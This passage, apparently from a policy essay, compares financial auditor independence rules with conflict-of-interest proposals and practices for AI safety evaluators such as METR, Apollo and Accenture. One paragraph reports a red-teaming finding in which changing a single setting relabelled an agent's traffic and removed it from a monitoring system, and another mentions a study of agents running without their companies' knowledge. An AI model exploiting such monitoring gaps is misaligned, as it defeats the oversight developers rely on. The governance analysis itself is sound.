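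The SEC said the old rules were broader than necessary to protect investors, but didn't claim that restricting fewer people would make auditors more independent. The profession had been discussing the change for years, so the PwC review can't have been the only reason for it. Still, the review's results fit the SEC's argument, since most of the violations came from people who had done no work for the client. The published figures don't show who supervised an audit or shared an office with its lead partner, so the exact number that would have remained violations under the new rule is unknown.

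Some of the strongest objections came from inside the profession. J. Michael Cook, a former head of Deloitte & Touche, thought no partner should have a financial interest in any of the firm's clients. Ray Groves, a former head of Ernst & Young, also preferred to keep the ban on direct investments by all partners. They and others argued that a firm should regard every client as a client of all its partners, and should be able to put any partner on an audit at short notice without first checking his investments. Another critic feared that people on the audit would pass inside information to colleagues who were free to trade on it. Other commenters, including Ernst & Young itself, wanted the ban to cover even fewer people for some kinds of investment.

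The argument about short notice applies rather well to AI evaluators. METR and Redwood had to assemble a team within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, which is easier if nobody on staff has shares to sell first. A small organisation might sensibly adopt the old rule for that reason alone, even though the SEC dropped it for large firms.

### When a client's employee joins the auditor

Under Rule 2-01, a former employee of a client who joins its audit firm may not take part in, or be able to influence, the audit of any period during which she worked for the client. This applies whatever her job was, and the rule sets no fixed waiting time.

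Suppose an accountant leaves her job at an audit client on 31 March 2026, and the client's financial year is the calendar year. She cannot work on the audit of the 2026 accounts, which will probably finish in early 2027, but she can then work on the 2027 accounts. A colleague who left the client three months earlier, on 31 December 2025, can work on the 2026 audit as soon as he joins the audit firm, so he can begin auditing their old employer about a year before she can.

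This makes more sense as protection against self-review than as a way to let friendships fade, because an accountant who works on the 2027 audit is checking a year in which she no longer kept the client's books. If she is still close to the finance director, only the general test and her own sense of propriety can keep her off the audit.

Under auditors' rules, the former jobs of METR's staff are therefore less of a problem than Gyges suggests. Someone who left Anthropic in 2023 and had sold her shares could help audit its 2026 accounts. The rules might still disqualify METR for other reasons, but not merely because its staff used to work in the industry.

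### When an auditor joins the client

The fixed cooling-off period in American auditing mainly concerns auditors who go to work for a company they audited. Congress introduced it in section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (15 U.S.C. 78j-1(l)), after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. An audit firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer or someone in an equivalent position worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit, in any capacity, during the year before the current audit began.

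The law lets the person take the job but bars the firm from doing the audit. The SEC's version of the rule also covers other posts with influence over the accounts, including director, general counsel and treasurer. It exempts most people who spent ten hours or less on the audit.

The wait can last more than a year. Suppose a company files its annual report on 1 March 2027. Under the SEC's rule, the next audit begins the following day. If an auditor who last worked on the company's accounts in February becomes its chief financial officer in July, her old firm can't do the 2027 audit, because she was on the team within the year before it began. To avoid this, she would have to wait until the company filed its next annual report, around March 2028.

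This rule wouldn't affect the AI researcher's move to the evaluator, because it covers moves in the opposite direction. It also wouldn't apply if she took part in the November assessment and returned to the developer in February 2027 as an ordinary researcher, because Congress chose posts whose holders prepare the accounts or are responsible for them. The closest equivalents at a developer are probably the chief executive, the head of safety and whoever signs the company's risk reports.

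If she returned to one of those posts, the evaluator would lose the right to assess the developer for a while. That might be bad for the public, because a developer could get rid of a troublesome evaluator by giving one of its staff a senior job. A listed company that did this to its auditor would have to hire another audit firm. An AI developer may have no equally capable evaluator to turn to, and in most cases no law would require it to look for one.

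Several proposals for AI use the term "cooling-off period" more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for such periods for moves in either direction between industry and audit roles, and for auditors to disclose their financial relationships. A fixed wait for people leaving a developer would be stricter than US audit law. Charnock and colleagues also list cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a developer's intellectual property. A period for that purpose would presumably stop an evaluator from carrying secrets to a rival, but might do little to keep her impartial.

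### Long service and advice

Sarbanes-Oxley also addresses the familiarity that can develop between auditors and clients during the work. The U.S. Code bars a firm from auditing a client if its lead partner, or the partner who reviews the audit, has worked on that client's audits in each of the previous five financial years. The firm can keep the client by replacing the partner. If METR had to follow a five-year limit, whoever began leading its embedded work at Anthropic in October 2026 could stay until late 2031. That seems a long time in a field where assessors may sit next to the developer's staff every day.

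While a firm audits a company, it may not keep the company's books, design its financial information systems, run its internal audit or perform management functions. The ban applies even if the firm does this work for free. The firm may provide some other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance.

METR's help with developers' safety policies would therefore raise a question under audit law even though it is unpaid. Commenting on a draft probably doesn't count as a management function, but deciding which test results should trigger extra safeguards comes much closer. If the researcher had helped the developer with such a decision after joining the evaluator, the evaluator itself would have the conflict, and moving her to another project would not remove it.

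### European and international rules

The EU Audit Directive requires member states to put similar rules into national law. Article 22 covers shares and past jobs, and Article 22a covers auditors who leave to work for a client. Many countries also base their professional rules on a code from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The directive and the code both have special rules for "public-interest entities", a category that includes listed companies.

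| Rules | Shares | Past employment | Future employment | Who is covered | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Rule 2-01 and Sarbanes-Oxley | No direct interest and no material indirect interest in the client | No part in, or influence over, the audit of a period when the person worked for the client | The firm can't audit a company if a recent team member holds one of the listed senior posts there | Shares: covered persons and immediate family. Past jobs: former employees of the client. Future jobs: audit team members | Shares: during the period audited and the engagement. Past jobs: periods worked. Future jobs: one year before the audit begins |
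| EU Audit Directive, Articles 22 and 22a | No shares in a company whose audit the person takes part in or influences; diversified funds allowed | No part in the audit if a job during the relevant period could cause a conflict or appear to | The auditor may not take a key management post or a seat on the board or audit committee | Shares and past jobs: auditors and others directly involved; the share rule also covers people close to them. Future jobs: key audit partners and other approved auditors | Past jobs: the period audited and the audit itself. Future jobs: one year, or two for key partners at public-interest entities |
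| IESBA code | No direct interest and no material indirect interest in the client | No place on the team for someone who was a director, an officer or had significant influence over the accounts in the period audited | At public-interest entities, a key partner's move to a senior or accounting post can disqualify the firm | Shares: the firm, the team, certain other partners and managers, and immediate family. Future jobs: mainly key audit partners | Past jobs: the period audited. Future jobs: until the client has issued accounts for at least 12 months that the person did not help audit |

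Under all three sets of rules, whether a past job at the client matters depends on the period being audited, and a fixed cooling-off period applies only when someone leaves the auditor. But the European cooling-off rule restricts the person who leaves, while the American one penalises the audit firm. If AI evaluators followed the European approach, a developer couldn't disqualify an evaluator simply by hiring its staff. Anyone offered a senior job at the developer would have to turn it down or wait.

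The international code is also more selective about past jobs. The researcher's job title wouldn't matter under the American rule, but under the international code the main question would be whether she had significant influence over what her new colleagues were assessing. If she had run the developer's monitoring team, she couldn't help assess its monitoring from her time there. The code wouldn't automatically exclude her if she had studied something unrelated, but the evaluator would still have to consider whether her old job threatened her independence.

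The code also covers cases like that of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. Members of an audit team must tell their firm when they enter job negotiations with a client. The firm must then deal with the threat to independence, for example by taking the person off the team or having someone else review their work. AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment doesn't require any of this.

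### A model has no financial year

The rule on past jobs is the hardest to apply to AI. A financial year has a start and end date, so it is easy to tell whether an accountant worked for the company during it. AI evaluators may examine a model, a monitoring system or the way a company makes decisions, none of which is tied to an obvious period.

One possibility is to use the months an assessment covers. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous embedded assessments, with a public report at least every quarter. If each quarter counted as a separate period, the researcher could have left on 31 March and started assessing the April-to-June quarter the next day. She might then test code she had written the week before.

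The rule could instead cover the whole time a company spent developing the model. But a model released in November might have begun training while the evaluator still worked there, and it might depend on data and software from models she worked on years earlier. If all of that earlier work counts, the rule might bar her from evaluating her old employer's models for the rest of her career, while the other defensible way of applying it to AI would not bar her at all.

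AI systems also keep changing after an assessment, whereas financial accounts describe a year that is already over. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An evaluator may have to reassess a system after each important change, so there may be no natural date on which a former employee's connection to it ends.

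A more sensible rule would tie the bar to a person's past work. The researcher would stay out of any assessment of a model, safeguard or policy that she had helped to build or approve, however long ago. She could assess other parts of the company, perhaps after a fixed break to let friendships and old habits weaken. This would keep the audit rule's protection against self-review without requiring an equivalent of the financial year.

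Such a rule would be easy to apply to an engineer who wrote one component, but much harder for someone who ran a safety team and had a say in almost everything. The evaluator would also need a reliable list of what each person had worked on. The developer usually has the best records, but it might want to keep certain people off the evaluation.

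## The case for role limits, recusal and disclosure

Opponents of strict exclusion mostly reason that someone who shouldn't write the verdict on her old employer may still be the best person to find a flaw in its monitoring system. They would let people with shares or past jobs at a developer take part in an evaluation, but would limit what those people decide and would tell readers about their ties.

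METR's red-teaming exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 shows why inside knowledge is useful. According to Charnock and colleagues, one monitoring system covered only the traffic that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from the monitoring altogether. An outsider could spend weeks before thinking to check the labels, while a former Anthropic engineer might check them on her first day. But if she wrote the labelling code herself, she might never check them because she remembers the code as fine.

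### Stricter rules for the person in charge

Miles Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for sorting people by role. Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024 and now leads AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so evaluators helped write the rules proposed for them. According to the paper, though, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

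The paper's main text says that individual evaluators "should have no direct financial stake in the companies they assess", which sounds as strict as the rule for financial auditors. However, a footnote limits the ban to lead evaluators, who should hold no direct shares in the developer and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Everyone else on the evaluation should disclose their shares but may keep them and still take part. Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in developers, and the footnote warns that excluding them all could leave too few qualified people, while including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts.

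Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who used to work at AI developers, but they accept that a long one might shut out too many people. In that case, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor with "a very specific technical remit" on a larger evaluation that someone else leads. The evaluator should justify any such departure from best practice and disclose it prominently. The paper doesn't set a length for the cooling-off period or define "recent".

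It also recommends public registers of evaluators' affiliations and financial stakes, and disclosure of advisory ties. A register would let outsiders look up a person's ties before an evaluation begins, when an objection could still change who does the work, instead of learning about them from a footnote in the final report.

Under audit law, the safety researcher who left a private developer on 31 March 2026 with $300,000 of vested shares couldn't work on the November assessment of her old employer. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues would allow her to spend November trying to get past one named safeguard, provided the evaluator disclosed her shares and explained why it needed someone who had left so recently. A colleague without shares would choose the safeguard, read her logs and decide what to publish. She probably couldn't lead the assessment even if she sold her shares, because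 she would have left only seven months earlier.

The argument for this division is that the lead evaluator makes most of the choices readers can't see. Brundage and colleagues give the lead responsibility for the scope, the conclusions and the reporting, so a biased lead could drop a question or soften a paragraph. A specialist with a narrow task has fewer such opportunities, though she still decides which attacks to try, and perhaps nobody else on the team knows enough to notice one she left out.

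Some of her findings would also be easier for a colleague to check than others. He can repeat an attack that she says got past the safeguard, but if she reports that she couldn't get past it, he has little beyond her word that she tried hard. A careful lead evaluator could accept her successes without retesting them and ask someone without shares to retest whatever she thought was safe. If she held shares in a rival developer instead, it would be sensible to check her successes too, particularly how serious she says they are.

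Role limits and recusal require at least two people who understand the subject. A single METR employee carried out the March exercise, so the work could not have been split between a lead evaluator and a specialist.

### Index funds, private shares and leads in name only

In footnotes, Brundage and colleagues raise three problems with their own proposal. The first is that an evaluator may hold shares in the developer indirectly, through an ordinary index fund or a company that has invested in it. They set no threshold for either case. They suggest adapting existing guidance on auditors' investments and say that such cases still need detailed standards.

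Private shares are harder to deal with because former employees may be unable to sell them at short notice. A rule that only bars shareholders from leading an evaluation is easier on them than full exclusion, since they can keep working on it while they wait for a chance to sell. It still keeps some of them out of the senior role for a reason outside their control. At a small evaluator, all the most experienced people might be in this position at once.

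The last problem is that a lead evaluator could be a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the work. Brundage and colleagues answer that this could happen whatever the conflict-of-interest rules were, so it isn't a decisive argument against having them. They add that lead evaluators should perhaps sign their findings, because research on financial auditing has found that signatures improve results.

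If an organisation's only real expert owns shares in the developer, a rule against shareholders leading evaluations gives it a reason to find a colleague who owns none and will sign what she writes, when it would otherwise have put her in charge. A signature mainly helps if the signer has something to lose by it. An accountant can lose his licence, but AI evaluators aren't licensed. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for evaluators and a body that could withdraw it, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Until something like that exists, an easier safeguard would be for each report to list who chose the tests, who ran them and who wrote the conclusions. Many scientific journals already ask for such a list.

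### The objection to a blanket exclusion

Charnock and colleagues argue more directly against exclusion. They say a ban on everyone with prior connections to a frontier developer would probably be "impractical and undesirable", because so few people have the relevant expertise. "Undesirable" is the stronger claim, since it implies that a ban would make evaluations worse even if evaluators could find enough staff.

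Their own account of the work gives some support to the stronger claim. They want embedded evaluators to judge whether developers' methods for making models behave well will still work on next year's more capable models. They say this may take expertise comparable to that of a developer's senior alignment researchers. Some people with that expertise have worked only at universities or nonprofits, but many probably gained it at a developer.

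The ban that Charnock and colleagues reject is broader than the serious proposals for exclusion. It would exclude Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI years ago and has sold her shares, while a ban on current shareholders would not. The scarcity of expertise may well be an argument against the narrower bans too, depending on how many people they would affect.

As alternatives, Charnock and colleagues discuss three measures, each aimed at a different source of bias:

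- Rotation means that different people carry out successive reviews of the same developer, so that an evaluator has less time to grow close to its staff. The new people have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and a small organisation may have nobody to rotate in.
- A cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a developer she has assessed, or one of its competitors, deals with the hope of a future job, but makes evaluation less attractive to people who might want to work at a developer later.
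- Disclosure covers financial, professional and personal conflicts. It makes them easier to see and manage, though it removes none of them.

The paper says that "proportionate disclosure and management of conflicts" is likely to be particularly important because the first two measures are costly. This is vaguer than the role limits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It doesn't specify how large a shareholding should exclude someone, or which roles a shareholder may not fill. An evaluator could follow it by taking a shareholder off the team or just by mentioning her in a footnote.

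Charnock and colleagues cite financial auditing as a precedent for disclosure. Before accepting a client, and every year after that, an American audit firm must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence, discuss the possible effects and affirm that it is independent. But the firm gives this statement to the client's audit committee, a group of board members who can question the auditors and hire a different firm. Auditors are also subject to bans on owning shares. Readers of an AI evaluator's published disclosure have no such powers, and often the evaluator is not subject to a ban.

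### What evaluators do now

Apollo Research has a stricter rule on shares than *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes. In norms published in November 2025, it says it recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. The rule makes no exception for junior staff or narrow technical tasks. Under this rule, the researcher with $300,000 of shares would have to stay out of the November assessment entirely, but she could work on Apollo's evaluations of other developers the same week.

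That is roughly how the US government treats its own officials. But Apollo decides who counts as having a financial interest, and its published norm gives no threshold. The norm covers interests in the organisation under evaluation, so as worded, it would let someone with OpenAI shares evaluate Anthropic. It doesn't mention former jobs or friendships. Apollo's other published rules on conflicts apply to Apollo as an organisation. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome or if the work would misrepresent its research, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

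METR relies more on disclosure. Its policy is to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest, so it can use someone with a tie that Apollo would treat as disqualifying, but readers should at least learn of the tie. Readers have to trust METR's managers to judge what is possible, because an evaluator can nearly always take someone off a project if it is willing to do the project badly or late.

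METR has a firm rule against donations from AI developers' employees, including donations made "at the direction of" those employees. The quoted phrase matters because wealthy donors often give through charitable funds, which formally own the money but follow the donor's advice on where to send it. Without the phrase, an Anthropic engineer could support METR through such a fund. The published wording doesn't mention former employees, though someone who left last year may hold as many shares as a current employee.

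METR also discloses developers' involvement in its risk assessments. METR's *Featured Research* labels each of the 22 assessments it lists as either a partnership or having no company involvement. Nineteen are partnerships, and the other three concern Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. The labels are easy to understand, but they cover only the organisation's relationship with the developer, not the people who did the work.

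The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to make such disclosures comparable. Brundage and colleagues report that it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and prohibits payment that depends on the results. These requirements go beyond the standard's checklist, whose question about simultaneous employment doesn't cover recent jobs. However, the checklist is the easiest part for readers to compare between reports. The Forum's later conditions for embedded assessments let each evaluator decide what mitigation a given tie requires.

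Developers have begun to accept disclosure too. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for pre-release model tests. OpenAI's November 2026 terms for embedded assessments include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, an approach closer to disclosure than to Anthropic's ban on shareholders.

A small organisation can combine all these tools. *Editorial standards and ethics*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, bars staff from owning individual stocks in companies the outlet covers, betting on their movements, or owning AI-related funds. Reporters whose spouses work for an AI company may not cover that company directly. They can still write about its competitors or the wider industry, but the article will disclose the conflict. This is stricter than US audit law in one respect, because it requires disclosure even when the reporter is writing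 about a competitor. But Transformer doesn't disclose friendships, whereas METR has disclosed evaluators' close relationships with developers' staff. The comparison between journalists and evaluators is also limited, since journalists less often start the job with private shares they can't sell.

### What METR's reports disclosed in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company could leave the project silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted this in the report only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

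The pressure to stay on good terms with developers affected this report, as it did the Hugging Face investigation. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. "In some cases we refrained from making an unflattering claim", it writes, because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good practice, but an evaluator who wants to stay on good terms with a company may find more unflattering claims about it hard to defend.

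The same report's AEF-1 checklist left out Tom Cunningham's former job at OpenAI. METR was hardly hiding it, since anyone could have found it online in a minute, but readers shouldn't have to search for every name in the credits.

The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is closer to what supporters of disclosure want, because METR disclosed its evaluator's job talks with the company. It's less clear how readers could use this information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

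METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A personal tie could matter most in such cases, because an evaluator hoping for a job could favour the kinder interpretation without noticing, whereas she would have to misreport clear evidence to help the company. Readers knew about the job talks, but they couldn't check the evidence to see whether they would have interpreted it differently.

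In October, Anthropic had described a narrower right to redact. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reported that METR could publish without prior approval, subject only to limited redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The words "such as" allow for redactions in other areas, but a reader of that announcement might not have expected Anthropic to remove most of the best evidence three weeks later. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

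Defenders of METR can point to its public criticism of developers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and wrote that it didn't think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". It objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions, and partly because METR's own research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR has many former employees of AI developers, so criticism this specific counts against the idea that such people can't bring themselves to criticise the industry. It is weaker evidence about embedded work, because readers can compare a review like this with Anthropic's published argument.

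### Who checks a disclosure

For the most part, nobody currently checks what evaluators' staff declare about their interests. Readers depend on evaluators to pass on these declarations, and the PricewaterhouseCoopers review showed how much such declarations can leave out. A public register would make them easier to find, but they would remain unverified unless someone checked them against financial records.

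Outsiders can partly check former jobs, because people list them on professional networking sites and in their papers. But no public record shows who owns shares in a private company. The developer or its share administrator has that information. An evaluator could ask new staff to let their old employer confirm what they still hold, but this would reveal to the developer the personal finances of the people assessing it. An accountant or ethics officer bound to confidentiality could check the records instead. The register could then list holdings in broad bands, as US officials' financial disclosures do, to give readers enough information without publishing anyone's exact wealth.

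The usual disclosure form, which asks about shares and job titles, misses some ties. Barnes, for example, has written about signing an agreement that included a promise not to disparage a former employer. She says that, as far as she recalls, fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, and she assumed that reasonable factual criticism was still allowed. But she thinks having signed it "probably had some effect", because she wanted developers to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. A form that asked about contracts might have revealed the agreement, unless the agreement also forbade her to mention it.

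In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined published AI evaluations and found that most omitted important context, including the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. They proposed that every evaluation come with a short standard summary, called an audit card, covering who did the work, what access they had and who reviewed it. Their sample predates AEF-1 and METR's 2026 reports, so reporting has probably improved since, at least among the best-known evaluators. Still, the finding weakens the claim that disclosure already works as the field's alternative to exclusion.

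### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even an accurate and complete disclosure may not help. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked participants to estimate how much money was in jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and received written advice from participants who had examined the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The experimenters told only some of the estimators about this incentive.

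Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. As a result, disclosure made their guesses less accurate and earned their advisers more money.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. An adviser who expects listeners to discount her advice can exaggerate to compensate. She also feels less obliged to protect a listener who has been warned, and biased advice seems more acceptable to her.

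The coin experiment doesn't apply directly to METR or Apollo. Its advisers were strangers who gave a few numbers, while an evaluator puts her name to a long report that colleagues will read and critics will attack. She seems unlikely to exaggerate deliberately to offset a reader's discount. The feeling of permission that disclosure can create is more worrying because it doesn't require dishonesty. It could also affect managers, who may look less hard for an evaluator without shares if they know that shares can be disclosed in a footnote.

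Readers of AI evaluations are in one way worse off than the people who guessed the value of the jar's contents, who knew that the adviser wanted a high number and could lower the adviser's figure to compensate. A reader who learns that one of six evaluators used to work for the developer doesn't know what correction to make, or to which paragraph.

Disclosure may work better among evaluators than it did in the coin experiment, because evaluators can sometimes get rid of their conflict and the advisers in that experiment couldn't. In the experiments reported in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they had to disclose it. They apparently liked being able to say that they had none. A public register might likewise encourage evaluators to sell their shares as soon as they can, or to turn down a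 consulting contract. It can't have this effect on someone who holds private shares and can't sell them.

Another reply is that exclusion depends on disclosure too. Apollo can't recuse a shareholder if it doesn't know about her shares, and a government ethics office relies on what officials report. The objection that staff may conceal or forget their ties therefore applies to every rule discussed so far. Exclusion also requires somebody to act on the information. This favours combining the two, with private disclosure to someone who can remove a person from the project and public disclosure of any remaining conflicts.

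That would suit the researcher with unsellable shares fairly well. Her new employer could recuse her from judging her old company's safeguards but still let her explain in writing how the monitoring system worked when she left. Her explanation would be part of the record, so a colleague could check its accuracy and a later reviewer could see how much the team had relied on it. Under American audit rules, even this advice could make her a member of the team. Supporters of role limits would say that the audit rule wastes her knowledge, and their argument is stronger here, because her colleagues can check a factual account of a system in a way that they can't check her opinion of whether it is good enough.

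In the last study of the coin researchers' 2011 paper, people came closer to discounting biased advice enough when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice. For an AI evaluation, this suggests that a second team without the same ties should examine the most important judgements and publish its own view, including any disagreement. Charnock and colleagues recommend bringing in several evaluation organisations where one lacks the expertise, and the same arrangement could also help check for bias. The second team would need access to logs and other evidence that readers can't see, and at present only the developer can grant it.

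## The view that who picks and pays the evaluator matters more

Rules on shares and former jobs leave the developer in control of access. An evaluator who owns no shares and has never worked in the industry still needs the developer to give her access, and her employer usually wants to evaluate the next model too. Some critics therefore think personal ties are the smaller problem. Few of them say outright that shares don't matter, but the firm prohibitions in the evaluators' open letter of September 2026 cover only organisations' ties to developers.

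### Dependence without shares

Suppose one member of a six-person team owns shares in the developer. Replacing her removes her financial interest from the evaluation. But her replacement and the other five members all work for an organisation that would lose its access, and perhaps its income, if the developer stopped inviting it.

Some evaluators admit to feeling this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new state laws on AI auditors, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Her account is second-hand and names nobody. METR refuses developers' money, but according to NPR it has disclosed in writing that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".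 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 show how restrictive those terms can be. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz also quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Balesni had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had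 asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, but nobody had a good answer.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews several studies of other kinds of inspection, which suggest that inspectors' results change when they depend on those they inspect. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the inspected firms paid them. Car owners who can choose an inspector tend to pick a lenient one, and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that gives them a bad result.

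Selling other services to the inspected company also seems to matter, although the evidence is more mixed. Emissions-testing stations with more chances to sell a customer something else were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. Financial auditors tended to do worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. But another study found no such effect on the quality of independent experts' reports for companies facing a takeover.

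Raji and colleagues don't compare the effect of depending on a client with the effect of owning its shares. The studies give good reason to worry about dependence, but they don't show that it is the larger problem. The argument that it is larger rests mostly on how many people each problem affects. Dependence affects everyone at the evaluating organisation, and no individual can end it by selling shares.

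### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to host outsiders, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is in charge of attacking models, testing their safeguards and assessing whether they behave as people intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in expanding this kind of work over five years.

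Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that they were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Accenture offers customers "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and a cybersecurity product that it launched with Anthropic.

If nobody on Faculty's team owned Anthropic shares or had ever worked at Anthropic, the team would satisfy a strict rule on shares and former jobs. But if it found that Claude's safeguards were easy to get around, its report could stop colleagues elsewhere in Accenture from selling a Claude system to a bank. Even without a personal stake, the evaluators could see that their employer would prefer a milder report.

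The open letter's clause on other significant business would exclude Accenture for this reason. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, cited the clause in connection with the company. By October more than 200 people had signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter also asks developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff and to leave editorial control with the evaluators. Some signatories are evaluators who may compete with Accenture for this work, so the clause on other business could benefit them. Still, Rule 2-01 places a similar restriction on US financial auditors. It disqualifies an audit firm that has a direct business relationship with its client, unless the firm is only selling the client professional services or buying its products as an ordinary customer. A joint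 business group would very probably break this rule.

Explaining its choice of evaluator, Anthropic says that Accenture's experience of how businesses and governments use AI informs its approach to safety, and that Accenture will bring this perspective to evaluating Claude. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported that Anthropic eventually wants governments or pooled funds to finance such work, and pays Accenture itself only because no such system exists yet. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, and Accenture will evaluate other developers too.

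These reasons explain the payment fairly well, but not the joint business. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict, and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. Accenture's experience is both a qualification and a source of conflict. It knows how businesses use AI because it helps sell it to them, much as a former employee knows a developer's monitoring system because she helped build it. If Brundage and colleagues' role limits applied to organisations as well as people, Faculty might run some of the tests while an evaluator with no other business with Anthropic wrote the conclusions.

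Accenture has an advantage over a small evaluator because it could easily survive losing Anthropic's fees. It also isn't tied to a single developer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. Having both as partners might keep Accenture from favouring one over the other, but it would still earn more if businesses in general trusted AI models.

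Anthropic may also have more say over Accenture's reports than over METR's. In October 2026 it told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. If Faculty counts as a new firm, the evaluator with the largest commercial tie to Anthropic would also have the least freedom to publish.

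### Shares in the evaluator

An evaluator's financial interests can also become those of its employees if they own shares in it. Accenture is a listed company, so a Faculty employee who owns Accenture shares would gain if the joint business did well. The gain would usually be tiny, because Accenture has so many other clients.

Employees of Goodfire, one of the four evaluators OpenAI chose in November, could have a very large financial interest in their firm's relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An employee with 0.1% of Goodfire might have made around $5 million from such a sale without owning any OpenAI shares. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that its leaders care about more than money, but a disappointed employee could still hope for another offer.

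A declaration that covers only shares in developers would miss both cases. It could easily also cover shares in the evaluator and any talks with a developer about buying the evaluator. Recusal wouldn't help much at a young company like Goodfire, though, because most of the staff may own shares in it.

### Letting someone else choose or pay

Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or an accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. Like Brundage and colleagues, they want an oversight board that would decide what auditors must examine and to what standard. The board could also discipline auditors who break the rules, or forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. In the audit systems they surveyed, which cover products from organic food to children's toys, auditors needed accreditation wherever the inspected company chose and paid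 its own outside auditor.

Who chooses the evaluator and who pays it are separate questions. If a fund paid Faculty but Anthropic could replace it at will, Faculty would still have a reason to please Anthropic. If a public body chose Faculty and fixed its fee, the source of the money would matter much less. Neither change would end the joint business group, so the public body would also need the power to reject Accenture because of that group.

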